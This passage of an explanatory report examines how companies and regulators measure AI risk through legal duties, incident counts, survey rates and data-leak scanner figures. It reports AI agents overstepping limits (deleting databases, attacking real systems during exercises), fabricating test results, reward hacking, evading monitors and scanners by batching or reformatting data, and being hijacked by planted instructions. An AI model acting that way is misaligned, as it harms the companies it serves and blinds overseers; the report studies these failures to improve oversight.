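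When the duty does apply, it will still leave the choice of indicators largely open, and much will depend on the provider's instructions. If the instructions for a recruitment system cover monitoring for biased rankings but not for hijacking, the employer could follow them and never check CVs for hidden commands.

Two of the earlier examples show how unevenly these laws apply. The recruitment agent that emails the shortlist and salary bands to an outsider causes a personal data breach, so an EU employer that discovers it would probably have to notify the regulator. From December 2027, the employer will also have to monitor the agent under the AI Act, because screening job applicants is a high-risk use. The finance agent that uses a stolen password to correct supplier invoices leaks no personal data, and bookkeeping is not on the high-risk list, so neither law would normally require the company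 to record what the agent did.

### Legal duties of AI developers

The largest developers have more specific duties, some of which explicitly concern internal use. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, Illinois adopted a similar one in July, and New York also has one. These laws apply in full to a "large frontier developer", which California and Illinois define as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue, with its affiliates, above $500 million. A big bank that buys its models from a developer is outside these laws, even though its revenue is well above the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as effectively a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states.

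| | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027; published framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Every year |

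California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This includes the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't specify which indicators an assessment should contain, so a developer could report the share of planted cases its monitor detects or write that it considers the risk low.

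The threshold for catastrophic risk is so high that a coding agent that cheats on its tests every day would rarely come near it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

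The definition of a critical safety incident comes closer to covering behaviours that an ordinary indicator might miss. Besides three categories that involve actual harm, it includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether the Hugging Face intrusion meets these conditions is debatable. OpenAI's models evaded monitoring during an evaluation, but the evaluation was designed to test hacking rather than deception, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the risk of a catastrophe rose. A developer that had several such cases and judged that none met both conditions could report zero critical safety incidents.

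The public will see little of this evidence. The summaries on internal use are confidential, and California exempts them from its public records law. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model used only inside the company therefore requires no such report, however widely staff and agents use it. From 2027, California will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents.

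California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer could be breaking the law if its framework promised to monitor all internal agents and it announced that it was doing so while knowing that half were unmonitored.

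Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have the audit done can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

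The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, includes provisions to protect the auditor's independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The report must describe the audit's method and the information the auditor reviewed, which should help readers judge how thorough the audit was.

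The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as part of a broader shift from requiring companies to document how they manage AI risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. How much the audit will reveal about internal AI use depends on what each developer commits to in its framework. If a developer commits to running a monitor over all its coding agents, the auditor can check the records to see whether it did. The law sets no minimum detection rate, so a monitor that runs on every session but misses half of the bad ones could still pass. As part of the required assessment of internal controls, an auditor could plant test cases and measure how many the monitor misses, but the law does not require this.

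## Counts of AI incidents

An incident count is the number of times something went wrong with a company's AI in a given period. Few of these events will meet the legal definition of a data breach or a critical safety incident, so the company has to decide what else to count. If it relies on the system staff already use to report outages and security problems, the count depends on what they notice and choose to report.

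### How an event reaches the count

Suppose a sales department asks an agent to list duplicate entries in its customer database so that a person can check them. The agent deletes them instead, and 40 of the deleted entries turn out to belong to separate, active customers. The agent overstepped its instructions and did damage, but the company counts this as an incident only if someone notices the loss, works out that an AI caused it and reports it, and the team that handles the report grades it as serious enough to include.

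The company might not notice for weeks, until a salesperson looks up one of the 40, and that salesperson may never learn about the other 39. Many companies doubt they would notice at all. In a survey described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their permissions. Business Wire adds that only 8% said their agents never had. If both figures come from the same question, 39% gave neither answer, probably because many did not know. Only 16% were highly confident they could detect agent-specific threats.

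Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders about AI agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that seven of them usually first heard from a customer or partner that an agent had acted out of scope. That count excludes companies that had such a problem but never learned of it.

The company must then attribute the event to AI. If the agent works through an employee's login or a shared account, the database log will list the deletions under that account, and an investigator may blame a colleague or a software bug. According to DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* (2026), 53% of organisations can fully trace an AI system's decisions back to the model and data behind them. The rest might find such deletions and still not know what caused them.

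An incident can be caught without anyone linking it to AI, as happened with one of Anthropic's in 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic told PyPI's staff about the incident after its July review. Until then, any count at PyPI that included the package would presumably have listed it as ordinary malware.

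An employee who has noticed the problem and identified the cause may still not report it. The salesperson can restore a customer's record from a backup in five minutes. Filling in an incident form takes longer, invites questions about who let the agent delete records, and might lead to the department losing a tool it likes. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 24% of respondents said that their organisations require a log entry when an agent exceeds its scope, and 11% said that theirs block the action automatically.

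Finally, someone assigns a severity. If the scale measures customers lost, money or downtime, the incident with 40 restored customers will get the lowest grade, and directors may see only incidents with higher grades. The grade will be the same whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. Anthropic's assessments show the difference between grading damage and grading behaviour. In July, it judged that the attack by Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact, because the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, it was most concerned about the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5 had gone to great lengths and disregarded a lot of evidence that its surroundings were real.

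These losses multiply, so if 60% of events survive each of the four steps, only about 13% reach the count.

### Why published rates run from 8% to 99%

Published surveys are little help to a director trying to judge whether a count of three incidents is normal. They put the share of affected companies anywhere from 8% (McKinsey's survey, as published by Stanford HAI) to 99% (EY, 2025). EMA and DigiCert report figures in between.

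| Survey | Share | What the company reported | Who answered | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 8% | An AI incident, under a definition that requires harm | People with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, at about 500 organisations | McKinsey, which sells consulting |
| EMA | 65% | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents | Cequence Security, which sells security for agents |
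| DigiCert | 78% | An AI-related security incident or an AI-related vulnerability | 1,001 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in the US, UK and Australia | DigiCert, which sells digital identity products |
| EY | 99% | A financial loss from AI-related risks | 975 top executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion | EY, which sells consulting and auditing |

Most of the spread comes from differences in what each survey asked. Sampling error is too small to explain it. With 202 respondents, EMA's 65% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

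McKinsey's survey used the definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. To qualify, an incident must result in injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The finance agent that corrected a ledger without permission would probably not qualify, because its corrections were accurate.

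EMA asked about behaviour, whether or not it did harm. Its results are the best evidence that wording matters, because they give two rates for the same respondents. TechInformed reports that the 65% consists of 29% whose organisations suffered a measurable impact and 36% who caught the behaviour before it had a material impact. Requiring an impact therefore cuts the rate by more than half. All of EMA's respondents worked at organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, which probably explains some of the remaining gap between the 29% and McKinsey's 8%.

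DigiCert's 78% combines incidents with vulnerabilities, so a company that tested its chatbot and fixed a weakness it found is grouped with one that lost customer data. The first company may well be safer. Not all of the incidents involve misbehaving AI. DigiCert's field chief technology officer, Mike Nelson, quoted in TechBuzz (2026), includes data leakage by employees who enter sensitive company information into AI tools among his broad categories of incident. eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* (2026) also cautions that the findings are self-reported and not independently verified.

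EY's 99% figure covers the broadest range of problems. The most common risks in its survey were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), negative effects on sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company could lose money on all three without an agent ever exceeding its permissions. EY conservatively estimates the average loss at $4.4 million, but a director can't use that figure to work out how often agents misbehave.

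Surveys that seem to ask about the same thing report different rates. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) gives a similar figure from research by the software company Gravitee. But Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026) reports that the software company ServiceNow found nearly twice that rate in Britain. Likewise, EMA's figure for agents with a measurable impact is 29%, while Cawley's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (2026) puts the figure at more than half of British firms. The countries and dates differ, and respondents can interpret "incident" very differently if a survey doesn't define it. Companies that sell software for managing or securing agents also paid for much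 of this research, and high figures help them sell that software.

Asking the same question each year should give a more reliable trend. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but 8% of about 500 is only 40 organisations, so a few answers could account for much of that rise. Respondents may also have used "incident" in more than one sense, because about 25% said their responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, three times the share that reported having had one.

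### Public databases

The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual figure stayed below 100 until 2022. Human editors review each submission, which keeps the records' quality high but slows additions. The database also favours English-language media and prominent cases. The editors are still adding incidents from past years, so the size of the increase may change.

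The OECD's AI incident monitor uses software to collect incidents from news reports in many languages. In early 2026 its six-month average was 326 incidents a month, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts are rising sharply, but neither is adjusted for the amount of AI in use, and press interest in AI has also grown.

These databases contain little about internal AI use because most of their cases begin with public harm. Stanford HAI gives three examples from 2025: antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, scams with fake videos of a Chinese actor, and fraudulent copies of a bankrupt retailer's website. In each case, members of the public saw the output or lost money. If an agent deletes customer records from a company's sales database, the incident gets into a public database only if someone at the company talks to a journalist or publishes an account.

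A rough calculation from McKinsey's survey suggests that the AI Incident Database misses many incidents. About 40 of the 500 organisations in the sample said they had been affected. If each had the smallest number of incidents consistent with its answer, together they had about 130, which is more than a third of the database's worldwide total for the year.

### A deletion that was hard to miss

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held real records. Lemkin posted about it on X with screenshots, and Replit's chief executive apologised publicly. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

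Several circumstances made this event easy to count. The data was gone, and its owner worked with it every day. The agent had disobeyed his explicit order, and he knew that no colleague had touched the database. He also had a large audience and no employer to discourage him from posting. In a company with 10,000 employees, the person who found the empty database might have worked in a different department from the person who instructed the agent.

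A less noticeable action could have done as much harm without anyone counting it. If the agent had changed one phone number in a hundred, the application would have kept working, and each wrong number would have looked like a typing error. Lemkin also complained that the agent had made up data and test results that hid faults in its work. He caught this because he was checking closely, but a busier user might have accepted the results and recorded the project as a success.

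Deletion can also go unnoticed. In the most damaging of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise because the two shared a name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic discovered the incident from its own transcripts, before any victim had complained.

### How Anthropic found its four incidents

At least one of the first three intrusions went unnoticed for 12 weeks or more before Anthropic began its review on 23 July. On the first day of the review, Anthropic found transcripts suggesting internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified all three incidents.

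The transcripts showed the problem clearly. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, and in each it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. An internal research model also concluded that its target was real and stopped its attack, but no person learned of this at the time. The runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to intervene if a monitor had raised an alert. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have exposed the problem sooner.

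Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also links the two events. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's count might have stayed at zero for much longer.

The fourth incident, from January, took at least six months to find. Anthropic's staff discovered the gap in the July search in August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. The outside investigation therefore helped correct the count before METR published anything. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent evaluators with continuous, employee-like access to AI developers could find weaknesses before they lead to incidents.

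Other organisations have since searched their own records. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is better evidence than a count of zero from an organisation that hasn't searched, although Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for the fuller search.

Even after incidents are discovered, the total depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic counts four incidents across seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four of them. A safety engineer looking for causes might count only one failure, the unintended internet connection. Any of these numbers is defensible, but a company that switches between them can make its record appear to improve.

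### Which of the four behaviours the count catches

Overreach is the behaviour that an incident count is most likely to catch, provided it breaks something that a person will look at, such as a database or a payment. The finance agent's ledger corrections do not meet this condition because they were accurate, so nobody would have a reason to complain about them. At Anthropic, overreach took months to reach the count even though it was visible in the logs and the company found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions.

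A company may record a hijacking as another kind of incident. If the recruitment agent emails salary bands to an outsider, the company might detect the leak and record it as a data leak. An investigator would have to find the hidden instruction in the applicant's CV to learn that an outsider had steered the agent. If nobody detects the leak, the company may find out only when the salary bands turn up somewhere else.

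When an AI system games a check, the result rarely looks like an incident. The customer-service agent that sends holding replies and closes its tickets improves the department's figures, so managers are more likely to praise it than to report it. Companies that find such behaviour may treat it as a quality problem. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, including notes that the model had addressed to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic described this as a training defect, and it is not among the four incidents.

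Concealed sabotage is the hardest type of incident to count because, when it succeeds, nobody knows there is anything to report. If an agent omits unfavourable tests from its comparison of two systems, the resulting document looks normal. The company might notice years later that it chose the worse system, but would probably blame bad judgement. Zero reported incidents is therefore almost no evidence that sabotage hasn't happened.

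### Near misses and rising counts

A near miss is an unwanted action stopped before it did harm. In EMA's survey, 36% of organisations had caught a near miss and 29% had suffered a measurable impact. If they counted only harmful events, more than half of those that had seen an agent exceed its scope would report none.

The best argument for counting near misses is that chance often decides whether an action does harm. Anthropic's internal research model appeared to have behaved better than Opus 4.7 because it stopped its attack. But when Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, and Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky. A count based on harm would treat the run that stopped very differently from those that continued, although they came from the same model.

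Near misses are also more frequent than disasters, so they provide more information about where safeguards are weak. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found errors in how it had set up its sandboxes. Models had used these errors, but without compromising anything outside. A count of harmful incidents would have excluded all of these cases, but the company now knows what to fix. METR published two near misses in which human attackers stole a key for public AI models and later probed METR's systems. Neither did much damage, but METR increased its spending on security in response.

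Counts of near misses can also mislead. If every blocked action counts, an agent that tries a forbidden command 500 times in a loop adds 500 to the figure. The count also includes only the near misses that someone caught, so it is no better at revealing hidden behaviour than an ordinary incident count. A company can reduce the first problem by grouping repeated attempts and recording what stopped each one. Four attempts that failed only because a server happened to be offline are more worrying than forty that a permission system blocked, because the forty show that the system works.

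Counting near misses or improving detection will raise the total number of incidents. Anthropic's count of intrusions rose from zero to four between 22 July and the end of August 2026, but all four had happened before the search began, so the increase reflected better information rather than a decline in safety.

A count can also rise while the number of bad events falls. Suppose a company had 100 bad events last year and detected 10% of them, and this year had 60 and detected half. Its count tripled from 10 to 30, while the true number fell by 40%. A board that ties managers' bonuses to a lower count would punish this improvement and give staff a reason not to report the next incident.

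Directors can ask for figures that help separate the two effects. Recording when each event happened and when it was discovered would show whether a rise comes from old events or new ones. Planting known cases can show whether the detection rate has changed. Dividing the count by the number of agent sessions adjusts for growth in use.

A company with two separate sources of reports can also estimate how many events both missed. Suppose employees report 20 events in a year, an automated monitor flags 30, and 10 events appear on both lists. The monitor caught half of the events that employees reported. If it caught half of all events, there were about 60. The company knows of 40, so both sources missed about 20. This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that the two sources are independent. Events that are hard for employees to notice are often hard for a monitor to detect too, so the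 true total is probably higher than 60.

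## Counts of data leaks and policy violations

Companies usually count an AI incident only if somebody notices and reports it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software automatically compares outgoing text and files with rules about sensitive data and records every match. Companies first bought this software to stop employees from sending out card numbers and contracts, and many have since extended it to chatbots.

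### From text to logged violation

A scanner can check only the data that passes through the place where it sits. The usual places are:

- The browser, where it reads what an employee types, pastes or uploads into a website such as ChatGPT.
- The device, where it monitors copying, printing and uploading from any application on a laptop.
- The network, where it inspects traffic between the company and the internet, provided it can decrypt it.
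- The application interface, or API, through which programs exchange data. A scanner connected to a cloud service this way can inspect the files and messages inside it.

Coverage varies a lot between these places. Microsoft says its DLP product can cover chatbots including ChatGPT, Google Gemini, DeepSeek and its own Copilot from the Edge browser, but only the network option extends to its catalogue of more than 34,000 cloud applications. Microsoft's *Deploy Endpoint and Browser DLP Policies for AI Data Locations* warns that scanning only on servers creates "a false sense of security". Copilot might refuse to use a highly classified document, but an employee could still copy it off a laptop.

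The simplest way to recognise sensitive data is by its pattern. A rule for payment cards looks for a string of digits of the right length, checks that the last digit is consistent with the others, and looks for a word such as "expiry" nearby. This method works well for card numbers but badly for merger plans, which have no standard format.

A fingerprint is a coded copy of data the company already holds, such as customer records. The software compares it with outgoing text and can recognise a real customer's name, but usually not a reworded summary of the original data. A classifier is a machine-learning model trained on examples of, say, contracts or source code. It can recognise a document that matches no pattern, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Many companies also label files as confidential and have the scanner look for the label.

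Labels and fingerprints work only if the company knows which of its data is sensitive. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 3,120 security and IT professionals in which only 39% of companies could fully classify their data.

A rule also specifies how much data triggers it, which destinations it covers and what happens next. The software might show a warning, block the transfer unless the employee gives a reason, or block it outright. Microsoft's product logs all monitored activity by default, but raises an alert only if an administrator has set the rule to do so. It can also combine several matches into one alert. A dashboard figure for "violations" could therefore count either matches or alerts, and an administrator can reduce the number of alerts by changing a setting. One of Microsoft's dashboards keeps alerts for only 30 days, so a quarterly total taken from it would omit about two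 months.

### One customer list, moved twice

Suppose a company prohibits staff from sending more than 50 customers' contact details to an unapproved service. A sales employee wants to remove duplicates from a list of 500 customers and pastes it into a personal ChatGPT account on a work laptop. Scanning software on the laptop reads the pasted text, finds 500 email addresses, checks the destination and shows a warning. The employee selects "business need" and continues. The software logs the employee's name, the time, the website, the type of data and the reason given, and the count rises by one.

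A week later, a colleague asks an agent to prepare the same list for a spring campaign. The agent has valid accounts in the customer database and the marketing platform, both of which the company has approved. It copies the 500 records from the database to a marketing workspace that an outside advertising agency can open, although nobody asked it to share the list with the agency.

| Location of the scanner | Employee pastes the list into a chatbot | Agent copies it between approved applications |
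|---|---|---|
| Browser or laptop | Reads the paste and logs a violation | Receives nothing |
| Company network | Reads the text if it can decrypt the traffic | Receives nothing if the two cloud services exchange data directly |
| Application interface | Receives nothing from a personal account | Reads the records, but the rule allows this destination |
| Added to the count | 1 | 0 |

The agent's transfer may be the more harmful of the two, because another company can now open the list. DLP software could catch the transfer with a rule about who has access to the destination, and Microsoft's product can check whether someone has shared an item outside the organisation. But the company in the example wrote its rule for employees who use the wrong website, so the rule checks only which application receives the data.

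The count also depends on how the agent divides its work. If it sends the list to an unapproved service in ten batches of 50, the rule never applies, because no batch contains more than 50 customers. With a threshold of 20, the same transfer would count as ten violations.

### Violations and breaches

An activity counts as a violation if it matches a rule, even if nobody breached confidentiality by obtaining data they had no right to. Netskope, which sells cloud security software, includes attempts in its definition of an outgoing data violation, so a transfer that the software stopped can count the same as one that succeeded.

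Suppose a company records 223 violations in a month. Its software blocked 150 of them, 40 contained invented test records, and 25 went to an approved chatbot whose supplier has agreed to keep the data confidential. In the other eight, real customer data reached someone's personal account. A privacy lawyer would want to examine those eight, but a dashboard that shows only the total would look the same if there were none or 80.

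A breach can also happen without a violation, as the advertising agency's access to the list shows. Software can also fail to enforce a rule. In early 2026, a coding error in Microsoft 365 let Copilot Chat use emails labelled confidential, even when a company had a DLP policy to prevent this. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) says the error affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported it on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

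During those two weeks, an affected company could truthfully have told its directors that it had a policy in place. Its violation count would probably not have revealed the failure, because software does not record violations of a rule it fails to apply.

### What the published figures measure

The best-known figure, from Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026, is that the average organisation had 223 violations a month involving generative AI, twice as many as a year earlier. The top quarter of organisations averaged 2,100. The report uses anonymised data from Netskope's own platform between October 2024 and October 2025. Source code accounted for 42% of violations, regulated data such as health and financial records for 32%, and intellectual property for 16%.

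Netskope sells data loss prevention software, so it benefits if these numbers alarm people. But the numbers come from recorded traffic, which makes them better evidence of what the software flagged than a survey would be. They are much weaker evidence of how much data leaked. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data policy for generative AI, and Netskope considers the total an underestimate for this reason.

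A company with 40 violations a month may have careful staff, few staff or hardly any rules, so its count doesn't show that it is five times safer than average. Size doesn't fully explain the gap between the average and the top quarter, because 13% of AI users in the top quarter committed violations, compared with 3% in the average organisation. Either stricter rules or more careless employees could produce that difference.

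Growth in use also affects the count. Netskope's July 2026 report put outgoing violations at 69 a week in the average organisation, up from 44 a year earlier. Over the same year, weekly prompts rose from 1,498 to 4,731. Violations rose by 57%, while violations per 100 prompts fell by half, from about 2.9 to 1.5. Employees may have become more careful. Netskope also attributes most of the extra prompts to agents, whose prompts may contain less sensitive data, or contain it in forms that the rules don't recognise. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that use has become safer.

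Totals from different suppliers are not comparable. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, counted more than 410 million DLP violations related to ChatGPT in 2025. At Netskope's average of 223 a month per organisation, that total would require about 153,000 organisations. A few very large customers could explain part of the difference, but the two companies may also count matches differently. The violations Zscaler counted rose by 99% in a year when transfers of company data to AI tools rose by 93%, so most of the increase could reflect greater use.

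BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, paid for a survey of 400 people who make IT security decisions, half of them in the UK and half in the US, all at companies with a workforce above 500 (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*). Of these, 47% said their organisation had had sensitive data exposed through an AI tool. Within that group, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved, which is about 36% of the whole sample.

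The answers reported in *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools* (McCague, 2026) depend on what the respondents were able to find out. Only 48% could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. Some of the 53% who reported no exposure may have had no way of knowing about it. The findings appear on the website of BlackFog, which advertises a product for controlling AI and agents. BlackFog has a commercial reason to emphasise the risks of approved tools, since a company that trusts its approved chatbot has less need for another layer of security.

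IBM sponsors an annual study of actual breaches. For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird gives the figure as 21%, up from 13% the year before.

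Every organisation in IBM's sample had suffered a breach, so a director can't use the 21% to estimate how likely an ordinary company is to have one. IBM also sells data security products and promotes them beneath its article on the findings. The study is more useful for judging how long a count of breaches can stay wrong. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the average time to identify a breach at 183 days. At that pace, if a breach began on 1 January, the company would discover it in early July, after two quarters had ended with no breach on record.

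### Shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without company approval, often through personal accounts. Netskope reported in July that 30% of AI users at work used only personal applications and another 14% used both personal and company-managed ones. The share using personal applications fell from 2023 until around March 2026 but has since partly rebounded.

Even these figures cover only the traffic that Netskope's software inspects. An employee who photographs a customer list with a private phone and uploads it to a chatbot over a mobile connection doesn't appear in them. Microsoft's controls on pasting and uploading similarly apply to devices the employer manages. If a company blocks ChatGPT on work laptops and some employees switch to their phones, its violation count falls while the leaks continue.

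Conversely, the count can rise when a company gives staff an approved chatbot, even though the data is probably safer with a supplier under contract than in dozens of personal accounts. Microsoft's compliance software, for example, can record prompts and responses from the AI applications it supports, so sensitive text that employees used to send from their phones now appears in a log.

Studies differ on how much of the problem shadow AI causes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, in IBM's study, the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled in a year, to 43%. BlackFog's 77% figure for approved tools can also be true, because one incident can involve both kinds of tool, and IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach. Approved tools also tend to have more users and closer connections to company data, which creates more opportunities for exposure. A company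 that counts only unapproved use would miss most of the problems BlackFog describes.

In BlackFog's survey, 32% of respondents could detect shadow AI but not consistently prevent it (Coker, 2026, *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too*). Agents acting for employees fell outside existing controls for 56% of respondents, and for 70% of those in technology and telecoms, by their own account.

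One reason is that agents rarely use a browser. They usually reach a model through its API, at a different internet address from the one employees visit. Netskope found that 70% of organisations had traffic to OpenAI's API address. A browser scanner would not read that traffic.

### Hijacking as a route to a leak

An agent is an attractive target for hijacking if it can read confidential data, reads text from strangers and can send information out, because an attacker can use the agent's access without stealing a password. The recruitment agent, for instance, already has permission to read salary bands and send email.

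A September 2026 case involved Agentforce, the agents that the software company Salesforce sells to work with customers' sales records. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported weaknesses that exposed those records to attackers through planted instructions, without any employee clicking on anything. A rule against unapproved chatbots would not have flagged this, because a company using Agentforce would have approved the agent and allowed it to read the data.

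Exposure doesn't prove that a criminal took any records, but *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* reports that security incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million in the company's study.

Alerts about hijacking are much rarer than alerts about outgoing data. Lagonsin (2026), in *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*, reports that of every 10,000 AI alerts, 8,752 are for outgoing data and 129 are for prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its restrictions). The 129 include attempts by a company's own staff. Hijacking may be more common than the alerts suggest, because software can recognise a card number far more easily than a malicious instruction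 written in ordinary English.

Even if a scanner stops the recruitment agent's email, the scanner's log records the sender, the recipient and the type of data, but not the CV containing the instruction that caused the email. A reviewer could therefore blame the violation on a careless recruiter and leave the agent vulnerable to the next CV with the same instruction.

### A tool built to watch people

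DLP works best against an agent's crude transfers. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the variables stored on the PC and leaked live passwords. A scanner on the right channel could have caught this overreach, because some passwords and access keys have a recognisable format or sit next to the word "password". However, OpenAI has reported that a long-running model got past a scanner designed for this purpose.

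Other leaks by agents are harder to recognise. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 images in public code repositories, some showing customer records and unreleased features. A rule that searches text for email addresses can't find them in an image unless the software first extracts the words. Programmers also routinely upload files to repositories, so the uploads themselves would not look suspicious.

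Netskope has begun to count "downstream" violations, in which an AI service returns data that the user or agent has no permission to access. Over a year, these rose from 12 to 31 a week in the average organisation and from 72 to 206 in the top quarter of organisations. Netskope links the rise to the spread of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools.

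This count is probably the closest of the DLP figures to a measure of overreach. If the finance agent requested and received payroll records, a scanner on that connection could log a violation, but only if the company had already decided that the agent may not read them. If the company gave the agent access to everything, nothing the agent read would break a rule, so the count depends on access controls. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that searched for the records from one that received them by accident.

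When the finance agent corrected the ledger without permission, no sensitive data left the company, so the scanner had nothing to flag.

Counts of leaks and violations are even less suited to detecting an agent that games a check. The customer-service agent that closes complaints after a holding reply, for example, sends customers only harmless text. The exception is when the agent games the data loss prevention (DLP) rule itself. If the rule blocks an agent from sending a customer list it has to deliver, the agent might convert the list into a format that the scanner doesn't recognise and send it again. The violation count would then show one blocked attempt and no leak.

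An agent may secretly sabotage its work by leaving something out. For example, it could omit from a report the test cases on which a cheaper system did best. The report would then contain less company data than a complete one, so a count of zero violations is no evidence against this kind of sabotage. A zero count is some evidence that the agent did not copy files to an outsider, but only if the agent would have used a channel the scanner covers and left the files recognisable.

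A company can test which agent violations its count misses by planting invented customer records in its database and having a test agent move them by every route it could use. If the scanner flags the records in a browser upload but not in a transfer between two cloud applications, a count of zero for such transfers is unreliable. The company can also report violations by people and by agents separately, whereas Netskope's published totals combine them. It can publish the share of each kind of traffic it scans as well, because a count of three violations by agents and 400 by staff offers little reassurance about the agents if the company scans 5% of agent traffic and 90% of browser use.

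## Error rates and checks on output quality

Companies use error rates and related quality measures to assess whether an AI system does its work correctly, which leak alerts don't show. These measures give the share of outputs that pass or fail some check.

### Ways of finding errors

The oldest method is for a person to review a sample of the work:

error rate = wrong outputs found ÷ outputs reviewed

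If an insurer's AI agent summarises 50,000 claims a month, a claims handler might read 500 randomly chosen summaries and find mistakes in 10, an error rate of 2% in the sample. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 3.6%.

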